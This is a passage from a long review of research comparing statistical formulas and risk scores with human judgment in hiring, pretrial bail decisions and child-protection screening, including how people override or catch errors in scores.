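Managers' incentives could explain some exceptions too. A manager at the test company told the economists that the people doing the hiring always had targets for filling jobs, such as 20 new workers by March 1, and often had targets for how many stayed for a short period, such as 90 days. A manager who is three people short in late February has a reason to hire a red applicant who can start at once. In the model, this hire implies a larger $k$ because it goes against the firm's interest in longer stays, but the manager may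 have correctly predicted that the applicant would soon leave. The study is therefore stronger evidence that discretion cost these firms money than that the managers judged applicants poorly.

Hoffman and colleagues also warn against applying the result to more complex jobs or to teamwork, where a manager's impressions may be worth more.

### The same facts, combined two ways

Other studies have compared experts and formulas that were predicting the same thing about applicants. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples in which experts and formulas had combined information about the same kinds of applicants. Sarbin's freshmen and Dawes's graduate students are among them. The experts used judgment, alone or in a group meeting, which personnel psychologists call the holistic method. They sometimes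 had more information than the formula and never had less. These are the average validities:

| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula | Formula, estimated for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Promotion | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

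Kuncel and colleagues report that the formula improves predictions of job performance by more than 50%, from .28 to .44. The .44 figure depends on the employer refining the weights as results come in. An employer who applied the formula unchanged to new applicants should expect .40, an improvement of 43%. For promotion, the same adjustment eliminates the formula's lead.

Five of the nine job performance samples used equal weights, which need no such adjustment. The formula predicted better in all five, by .07 to .12. Before any adjustment, it predicted better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54. But the collection is small, and the training result comes from only 188 people.

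Suppose 1,000 people apply for 300 jobs, and half the applicants would do the work well. Choosing at random would give about 150 good workers. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, hiring the 300 people experts rate highest would give about 189 when the experts' ratings have a validity of .28. A formula with a validity of .40 would give about 207. That is 18 more good workers from the same applicants and information, or about one more for every 17 jobs.

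Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires 30% of applicants, holistic judgment loses about a quarter of the gain from selection. In this example the loss is about 30%, because the experts add 39 good workers to the number random hiring would produce and the formula adds 57. Neither figure is the share of hires who are mistakes.

### Why managers keep the choice

Most employers still leave the final choice to judgment. *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (Highhouse, 2008) describes a survey of 206 human resources professionals who agreed by more than three to one that tests are effective for evaluating candidates. They agreed by a similar margin that an informal talk reveals more, and that a person can "read between the lines" to tell who is suitable. In another study, retail managers gave any trait more weight when it came from an interview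 than when it came from a test.

Interviews may feel informative even when they contain no information. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had 76 students interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for one semester. In one version, the interviewee secretly gave random answers after the halfway break, saying yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in the question. The interviewers didn't notice, and they rated these interviews at least as useful as the honest ones.

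The students also had the interviewee's earlier grade average, which alone would have predicted the new grades with a validity of .65. Their predictions had a validity of .31 for people they had interviewed and .61 for people they hadn't. Dana and colleagues think the extra impressions drew attention away from the earlier grades. The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that they don't help. The interviewers were predicting only seven different semester averages, and when other students watched recorded interviews in a second experiment, their predictions were about as accurate with the interview (.28) as without one (.26). In a third experiment, 57% of students said they would rather have an interview with random answers than none at all.

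In *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016) asked people responsible for hiring to predict job performance. Those who saw impressions from an unstructured interview as well as test scores were more overconfident than those who saw only the scores. They were also less accurate, according to the Scientific American article *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*.

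Like Pennsylvania's parole interviewers, managers often get no feedback on the people they turn down, as *Why don't they learn*, a reply to Highhouse, points out. The medical school in Houston got such feedback after a new Texas law forced it in 1979 to take 50 more students, whom it had already rejected largely because of interviews. By the end of medical school and a year of further training, these students had done about as well as the ones the school had preferred.

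Managers also have to answer for their hiring choices, and Highhouse argues that they worry about losing credibility as experts if they rely on a test. An employer who uses a formula knows in advance that it will leave most of the differences in job performance unexplained. Employers have no such estimate of the error in their feeling that a candidate would fit in, so it is easier to be optimistic about that feeling.

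The public often expects a person to decide, too. In 1990 a national commission on testing said nobody should lose a job or a college place because of test scores alone. In a 2003 Supreme Court case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor criticized the University of Michigan's admissions system as "a nonindividualized, mechanical one." But a manager's discretion can be hard to defend in court. Kuncel and colleagues note that employers worried about discrimination claims may use fixed weights to show they treat applicants alike.

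Kuncel and colleagues do not expect employers to give up judgment soon. They suggest using a formula to reduce a large group of applicants to a short list, or letting experts make limited adjustments to its scores and record their reasons. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that after such a screening, the average quality of hires rises as the manager's scores become less like the algorithm's, provided the accuracy of both stays the same. A manager who looks for what the algorithm has already measured adds little. The manager's scores still have to be accurate, which is hard for a manager to judge just after a good interview.

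## Judges who set bail with a risk score in front of them

Bail records have the same gap as hiring records, because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released or how a rejected applicant would have done the job. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money, or refuse release altogether. The decision often takes only a few minutes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) cites an estimate that two thirds of people in American jails are awaiting trial.

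Bail decisions suit a formula better than most legal decisions. A judge who sentences someone may want to punish or deter, but a judge setting bail is usually supposed to consider only whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Courts record missed dates and police record new arrests, so researchers can check the predictions within months.

Many courts now give judges a risk score. More than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine factors, mainly earlier convictions, missed court dates and the defendant's age. It rates the risks of a missed hearing and a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags some defendants as a risk for violent crime. Its designers set the points using about 750,000 past cases. A separate table turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022),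 local officials such as judges, prosecutors and public defenders fill in that table, and their choices reflect policy goals, state law and the money available for supervision.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and judges release 70 of them and jail 30. Of the 70, 14 (20%) miss court or get arrested again. If the other 30 would have done so at the same rate, that would be six people. But the judges may have jailed them for good reasons that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, and perhaps 15 would have missed court or been arrested again. The court's records would be the same either way. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

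Any test of a formula against judges has missing outcomes, because if the formula would release someone whom the judge jailed, no one can observe what that person would have done on release.

Researchers can get around much of the problem where courts assign cases almost at random, for instance to whoever is on shift. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because chance decided who went before which judge, the two groups of 100 are alike on average. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and have the formula pick the ten riskiest for jail. If the remaining 80 cause less trouble than the 80 the strict judge released, the formula chose better than the strict judge.

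*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) used the lenient judges in this way to simulate replacing New York City's judges with a formula. The formula was a machine learning program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Even the most lenient judges had jailed some people, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what would have happened if those people had been released. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% if the formula had jailed as many people as the judges did, or the formula could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

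The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The stricter judges drew the extra people they jailed from every level of risk, rather than just from the riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, as Goldberg's models of clinicians had done with personality tests. Kleinberg and colleagues took this as a sign that judges respond to noise as if it were information.

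These gains are simulated, and 24.7% and 41.9% are upper estimates. Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and his results support part of the conclusion. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk, and found that a formula improved on the judges if it took over only the decisions where they made such mistakes. Whether it should take over every decision depended on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone needlessly.

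### What an override is worth

Kleinberg's team compared judges with a formula that would replace them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who already had a score and could override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city.

The city had built its own points score from local records and updated it several times. The recommendation was jail for the about 16% of defendants who had the highest score for new arrests, and release for everyone else. Judges saw the recommendation in a written report, along with facts that the score did not use, such as a detailed description of the charge, whether the person was homeless, and any concerns the pretrial officer had noted. They usually decided from this report before the hearing, which was by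 video and lasted less than five minutes.

The judges overrode the score in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for jail. Unlike federal probation officers, whose overrides almost always raised the risk level, these judges overrode the score about equally often in each direction.

An override may simply mean that a judge is more lenient or stricter than the people who designed the score. To separate this from a disagreement about who is risky, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate:

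$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{formula}}(R_j)$$

$M_j$ is the share of the people released by judge $j$ who missed court or were arrested again. $R_j$ is the share of defendants the judge released, and $M_{\text{formula}}(R_j)$ is what $M_j$ would have been if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 (16.3%) miss court or are arrested again. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores (13.8%) would have done so, the judge's overrides raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The difference is zero for a judge who is stricter than the designers but ranks defendants as the formula does.

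Evaluating the formula requires estimating how the people judges jailed would have behaved if released. For each level of the score, Angelova and colleagues took everyone at or below it and plotted each of the 62 judges by release rate and by the trouble rate among those released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far. The estimates rely mainly on cases being assigned to judges nearly at random. When the researchers instead tried every possible assumption about the jailed people, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

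The economists estimated that about 90% of the judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released people by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The result held when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones. A more complex machine learning formula lowered the rate by only another 0.4 percentage points compared with the city's points score, so a simple sum again captured most of what could be predicted from the recorded facts.

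An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. This figure is less certain than the 90%, with a plausible range from about 40% to nearly all the judges. A lottery would release a cross-section of defendants, so the share who cause trouble should match the average for all defendants, which Angelova and colleagues put at 14.7%. Among the people the judges released, it was 15.9%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have caused trouble if released, so the judges seem to have jailed safer people than they released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of two percentage points in the 14.7% would change it by about twelve points.

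Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have produced a lower rate of trouble among released defendants than the judges' decisions did. But it would have led to trouble in more cases overall, about 14.7 of every 100 compared with about 13.2 under the judges, because the judges released fewer people.

### The judges who beat the formula

The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the formula when they overrode it, though the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 14. Luck alone doesn't seem to explain their results. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of .64 after allowing for chance. Meehl had no such evidence about the best clinicians in his studies.

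The economists wanted to know what the good judges had in common. They could not reliably rank individual judges, so they compared those who were very likely to be worse than the formula with all the rest. The rest are a larger group than the 10%, and probably handled about a fifth of the cases. They lowered the trouble rate by 1.5 percentage points compared with the formula, while the judges who were very likely to be worse raised it by 3.5.

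The better judges did not override less often than the others, and did not differ noticeably from them in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only one of several traits to show a clear difference, and it could quite possibly be due to chance.

The better and worse judges used the facts in the score in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically, both a little worse than the formula. The better judges outperformed their model, and the worse judges underperformed theirs. In lens model terms, the better judges had a positive *C*, meaning that they used valid information that the recorded facts did not capture, while the worse judges added noise.

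The reports show some differences in how the two groups used the extra information. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people with a serious concern noted by the pretrial officer, both of which did predict trouble. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the worse judges gave more weight to race, and the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

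Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges behaved after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while free before trial. Such a case gave the judge almost no information about the next defendants, and usually a different judge had released the person. The worse judges' release rate still fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change. Across all judges, nearly all the extra jailing fell on non-white defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 points, compared with less than one point for white defendants.

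Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, and less likely to demand money. As in probation, the supervision and treatment may have prevented some of the trouble. The study counts every decision as either release or jail, so it can't separate that effect from better prediction.

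The minority of judges who improved on the score are still the best evidence that some people can use a formula and do better than it, which Meehl's broken-leg example allowed for in theory. A court would find it hard to let only these judges override the score, because even hundreds of cases per judge were generally not enough to identify them in this study. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts matter, telling them what happened to people they released, and adding the useful facts to the formula.

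### A trial in Wisconsin

The only published randomized trial of a risk score in real bail hearings suggests the opposite. Kosuke Imai, a statistician and political scientist at Harvard, and several colleagues ran it in Dane County, Wisconsin, and described the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, and the case number, which was effectively random, determined whether the judge saw it. The judge could accept, modify or ignore its recommendation.

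Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. In each case, the judge had to choose between cash bail and a "signature bond," which lets the person leave without paying. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again, and giving a signature bond to someone who was arrested again.

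Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows what the people with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment of the score solves this for one comparison, because the cases with and without the score should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose the judge gives signature bonds to 60 such people per 100 cases without the score and 62 with it. Then the judge must have imposed needless cash bail on two fewer people per 100 with the score, although nobody can identify those two people.

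The judge's error rate was practically the same with or without the score, with no significant difference in either kind of mistake. After seeing the score, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 5.6% more of the cases but still went against it in roughly 30%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could only work out the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even under the assumptions most favorable to the PSA, its recommendations would have led to considerably more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, and would not clearly have missed fewer people who went on to be arrested. When they gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model now well behind the best, its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's.

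The evidence that the PSA was harsher than the judge is stronger than the evidence that it was less accurate overall. The PSA made clearly more mistakes in total than the judge only for non-white defendants. For defendants as a whole, the judge was clearly better only if needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as missing someone who is arrested again. Below that ratio, the difference is unclear, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. According to the study, its two conditions were the same judge with and without the score, so its results may be weak evidence about other judges.

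### How a useful score can lose

A formula can rank people better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again. A judge sets cash bail for 15 people, including seven of the 25. The 15 people with the highest scores include eight of the 25. But the local table recommends cash bail for the 30 highest scorers, of whom 12 would be arrested again and 18 would not.

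| Who gets cash bail | Needless cash bail | Later arrests missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| The judge's 15 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| The score's top 30 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| The score's top 15 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

The score makes fewer mistakes than the judge when it assigns cash bail at the judge's own rate, but more when it uses the cutoff that local officials chose. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a formula at the same release rate. The Wisconsin study tested the recommendations as they stood, including the cutoff. Both results can be right because the first study tested how well a formula ranks people, while the second tested a complete rule for deciding.

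There are other reasons to expect a weaker formula in Wisconsin. The PSA's points came from a large pool of cases from elsewhere, while the mid-Atlantic city built its score from its own defendants. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA, which leaves plenty of room for a judge who knows more to improve on the score. The judge in Dane County probably did know more, since Wisconsin law required the judge to consider things such as ties to the community, and the decision came at a hearing. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges worked mostly from a page or two that also contained the score.

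Nobody has yet shown which of these explanations matters most. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges decide from written files, without a live hearing. If private information from the hearing gave the Wisconsin judge the advantage, the PSA should look better in Utah.

### The same score with a recommendation attached

Albright's study separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. In Kentucky, judges made bail decisions over the phone with a pretrial officer, who could tell them whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. A judge could still require money bail by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough.

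The recommendation seems to have changed judges' decisions even though it gave them no new information about risk. Across about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who didn't have to pay bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before, so part of the change could have come from new information. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation made release without payment 30% to 40% more likely for people just below the high-risk cutoff. She then looked at people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned nothing new about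 them from a "low risk" label, but these defendants' chances of release without payment also rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released person commits a crime. The same worry about blame may keep probation officers from lowering risk levels. The explanation fits the results well, but the study did not measure what judges feared. They may instead have obeyed the new law because they read it as an instruction from the legislature.

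Before the law, only 32% of defendants were released without having to pay, while the new recommendation covered about 90%. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended release without payment for scores below 4. The state set the cutoff at 14, on a scale that runs to 24. Both cutoffs are compatible with the same predictions, so choosing between them meant deciding how many people should have to pay for their release. The study measures what judges did and not how defendants behaved afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the additional releases were good decisions.

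### What accuracy leaves out

A court can't work out how many people to jail from accuracy figures alone. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city released anywhere from about 70% to more than 95% of defendants, and Angelova and colleagues evaluated each judge at the release rate that judge had chosen. Jailing more people will usually prevent some crimes and missed hearings, but how many days in jail that justifies is a question about liberty. The harms of jail are also harder to see than the harms of release, and hit rates don't measure them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everybody would have freed about 1,950 more people a year and brought them about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or around $30,000 a person.

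Standards of fairness can conflict with each other as well as with accuracy. Suppose that 40 of 100 defendants in one group would be arrested again, and 20 of 100 in another. A score treats the groups equally in one sense if, in both, it flags 60% of those who would be arrested again and 20% of those who would not. But in the first group, 24 of the 36 people flagged would be arrested again, or 67%, compared with 12 of 28 in the second, or 43%. A flagged person in the second group is therefore much more likely to be detained unnecessarily. Adjusting the score to make flags equally accurate in both groups would mean that it no longer flagged the same 60% and 20% in each. Unless the groups have the same rate of arrest, no imperfect score can meet both standards.

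Those arrest rates are open to question because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, many crimes never come to the attention of the police, and the number recorded depends partly on how heavily an area is policed. They have more confidence in studies of missed hearings, which do not depend on policing. Leaving the decision to judges does not avoid the problem of fairness. About two thirds of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had racial gaps in release at least as large as the formula's, among people who were equally likely to cause trouble. The more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

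A defendant may also want to respond to the reasons for a decision. With a published points score, a lawyer can show that a conviction in the file belongs to somebody else and have the total corrected. Court records are wrong or incomplete often enough for this to matter. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Simple rules based on court data could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions, but between 2% and 33% fitted none of these rules. The researchers read a sample of those cases and found that every one involved a mistake in the records, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

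Human judges do not necessarily give defendants more to argue with than a risk score does. In Kentucky two words were enough to justify an override, and in the mid-Atlantic city the judge had usually decided before the defendant appeared. Manchanda and colleagues found that a magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The second figure is hard to interpret. Magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all the cases, and two magistrates ruling at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time, so the matched cases must have been unusual in some way. The gap between 76% and 55% is still a sign that the outcome depends on who hears the case.

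Another weakness of a points score is that it gives a conviction the same weight however it came about. A defendant can prove that an old conviction is not theirs, but if it is genuine, only someone with the power to override the score can consider an argument that it should count for less. A court might reasonably keep the override for this purpose even if most judges use it badly.

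## Child-protection workers and a score that was sometimes wrong

Some of the odd bail decisions in Harris County came from mistakes in the court's database. This suggests that people can help by noticing when a formula has the wrong facts, even if they don't predict better than it does. A child-protection office in Pennsylvania accidentally tested this idea after it gave its staff a risk score in 2016.

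### The hotline and the tool

Teachers, doctors, police officers and neighbors in the United States make about four million reports of suspected child abuse or neglect a year, and no agency has enough staff to visit every family. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, the law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse as the state defines it. For other reports, most of which allege neglect, a call screener reviews the allegation and the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the investigator who visits the home finds serious danger, a court may place the child in foster care.

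Screeners could look up a family's history in linked county records, but had little guidance on how to use it. They used to dismiss about one in four of the reports that a formula would have rated most dangerous and investigate 48% of those it would have rated least dangerous, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that screeners never learned what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

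The county responded with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its designers used reports from 2010 to 2014 to build two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance of another report within two years if it did not. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in," although a supervisor could still dismiss the report. The first version had an AUC of about 0.70 for predicting foster care.

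### When the display was wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool was calculating some inputs incorrectly. Database queries were returning zero when there was something to count, so part of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. The county later explained that this could happen, for example, when queries searched the tables for finished records while the details of a new call were still in temporary tables.

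De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether screeners follow wrong scores. They later recalculated each score with the correct inputs and compared it with the one the screener had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low. The study covered 11,802 reports involving 27,575 child records and left out reports in which screeners had no choice or no score.

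Screeners did pay attention to the tool. The county went on investigating about 45% of reports, but among those whose correct score made them mandatory, the share rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They were less likely to go along with the display when it was wrong:

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory," all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
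| 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| 11–15, when the score was correct or too high | about 30% |

The investigators, who did not see the scores, opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the third row and for 15% of those in the fourth. This suggests that the screeners had picked out families who needed attention. The screeners were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Even there, they investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly labeled mandatory.

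The screeners had heard the allegation, which the tool did not use. They could also open the records themselves, which showed a family's history correctly even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had learned to read this material before the tool existed.

The screeners may not have noticed any mistake, though. A screener who relied on the file and gave the score little weight would also agree more often with the correct score, because the file and the correct score contain much of the same information. The study can't distinguish this from catching an error. A smaller worry is that records change as a case develops, so an investigation might itself have raised some of the recalculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered less than the fault.

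In a survey done for the county, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. When this happened, they told a supervisor, checked the data or contacted the technical staff.

### Checking a fact and making a prediction

If the tool counts no earlier investigations of a mother whose file shows four, a screener can see that the score rests on a false fact, which anyone can check. The error is as obvious as the hip cast in Meehl's broken-leg example. If the tool counts all four but the screener thinks the score is too high because the mother has changed, the screener is making a prediction, and experts have usually made such predictions less well than formulas. The faulty-score study is good evidence that people can protect a family from a score based on false facts, but not that they would improve on a score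 with correct inputs.

People reading one file at a time will also miss some faulty inputs. The county reports that changes in how behavioral health diagnoses were categorized made some of the tool's variables much more or less common than in the data used to set its weights. Because each file could look normal while the scores drifted, analysts had to find the problem by comparing large numbers of cases. The county admitted that its original checks were inadequate and began building automatic ones.

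Screeners' decisions are harder to judge when the score was sound. While the first version was in use, supervisors dismissed 39% of the "mandatory" reports. The county says many of these involved older children and allegations that did not feel like abuse to the staff. Hospital records showed that such children were at risk. Of the children with a foster-care score of 20, 0.65% went to the hospital for self-inflicted injury or attempted suicide, compared with 0.03% of those who scored 1. But investigating the parents is not always the right way to help a child in danger, and the county itself has considered steering these teenagers toward other services. A supervisor who dismissed such a report may have underestimated the risk and still made a reasonable decision.

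### A trial in Colorado

Only an experiment can show whether a score helps children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one from a large Colorado county, using a similar tool built by some of the same researchers. The results here come from the paper's February 2026 version. The tool predicted placement in foster care within two years, mainly from a family's earlier contact with child protection, and did not use the new allegation. Its AUC was 0.76.

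In this county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree on which families to investigate. For 17 months, a trial covering 4,681 children randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. Teams could see the scores for one group but not the other, and a household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams that could see a score were free to ignore it. They wrote it down in at least 73% of those cases.

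Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which neither the tool nor the teams had used. They combined six measures that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries, avoidable emergency visits and drug-related admissions, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.1. These children averaged 0.13 injury admissions each, 21% fewer than the 0.17 in the other group. (An earlier version of the paper reported 29%.) All six measures were lower, but none of the differences was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. The trial is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

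Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or shift toward families with high scores. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

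Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and left them more time for new information. Notes from the meetings partly support this. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention matters such as custody and siblings, with a similar increase for words such as "new," "prior" or "urgent." The benefits were concentrated in cases that were described as uncertain in the notes or took a long time to discuss. If they are right, the score helped by summarizing the file, even though the teams did not treat it as a recommendation.

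### The tool without the workers

No group in the trial let the tool decide, because state law requires agencies to investigate some low-scoring reports and forbids them to investigate some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills instead simulated the tool's decisions for the group whose teams did not see scores. They supposed that the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, which matches the share the teams investigated.

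Where the tool would have made the same choice as the teams, the economists used the real outcome. Where the choices differed, they made assumptions that favor the tool. If the teams had investigated a child whom the tool would have passed over, the economists assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. If the tool would have investigated a child whom the teams had passed over, the economists reduced the child's later harm by an assumed benefit and tried a range of values for it.

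Children did better when teams had the score than in this best case for the tool alone, but the difference was small enough to be chance. If we assume an implausibly large benefit from a visit, the two come out about even. Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool "outperformed either party on its own," which is too strong a claim about children's health. Still, leaving the choice to the tool would probably have had worse results than the best case, which depends on the unlikely assumption that visits help the children the tool selects and do nothing for those the workers select.

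They also asked whether the county should have required an investigation whenever the score was 20. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not have the score and only 0.1 above when it did. Teams with the score had already found most of the children the rule would have caught.

The workers had heard the allegation, which the tool did not use. The comparison therefore shows that this score should not decide alone, but not that workers would beat a formula that included the allegation, as the second version of the Allegheny tool does. Grimon and Mills think that leaving some facts out of the score may have helped, because the workers knew exactly which ones were missing.

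Other agencies have had different experiences. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyzes transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers ignored middling scores, noticed very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and did not take context into account. That is a fair criticism of a tool like Colorado's, but workers could use it to justify any override. In Northampton County, supervisors acted on the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals there. Access to a score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

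### Records of poor families

Critics' most serious objection is that the records contain more about poor families than about others. The first Allegheny tool drew on 21 sources, including records from publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, public benefits and the county jail. Treatment that a parent pays for privately does not appear in these records. The reports themselves can also reflect poverty, because allegations of unsafe or unsanitary living conditions are hard to gauge, as the Associated Press (2017) noted.

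The county replied that using a service did not automatically raise a score, and that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. The second version of the tool, introduced in late 2018, left out public benefits and most behavioral health records because, the county said, the data had become unreliable. The tool still uses jail and juvenile probation records.

Foster care is also an awkward outcome to predict because the system that uses the score also decides which children are placed in care. The county answers that a judge makes that decision after hearing lawyers for all sides. But a judge sees only families that have been reported and investigated, which is the selective labels problem again. The hospital records are better evidence for the score, because higher scores also went with more injuries, but they can't show that the score is equally accurate for rich and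 poor families.

The tool does not use race, but 47% of Black children had first-version scores of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI failures, summarizes an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union that found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch. The gap in investigation rates between reports about Black and white children had been 11 percentage points, and they found that the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. Both findings can be true, because the tool could have narrowed the gap without closing it. However, two of the three researchers in that study helped build the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities over the first 17 months.

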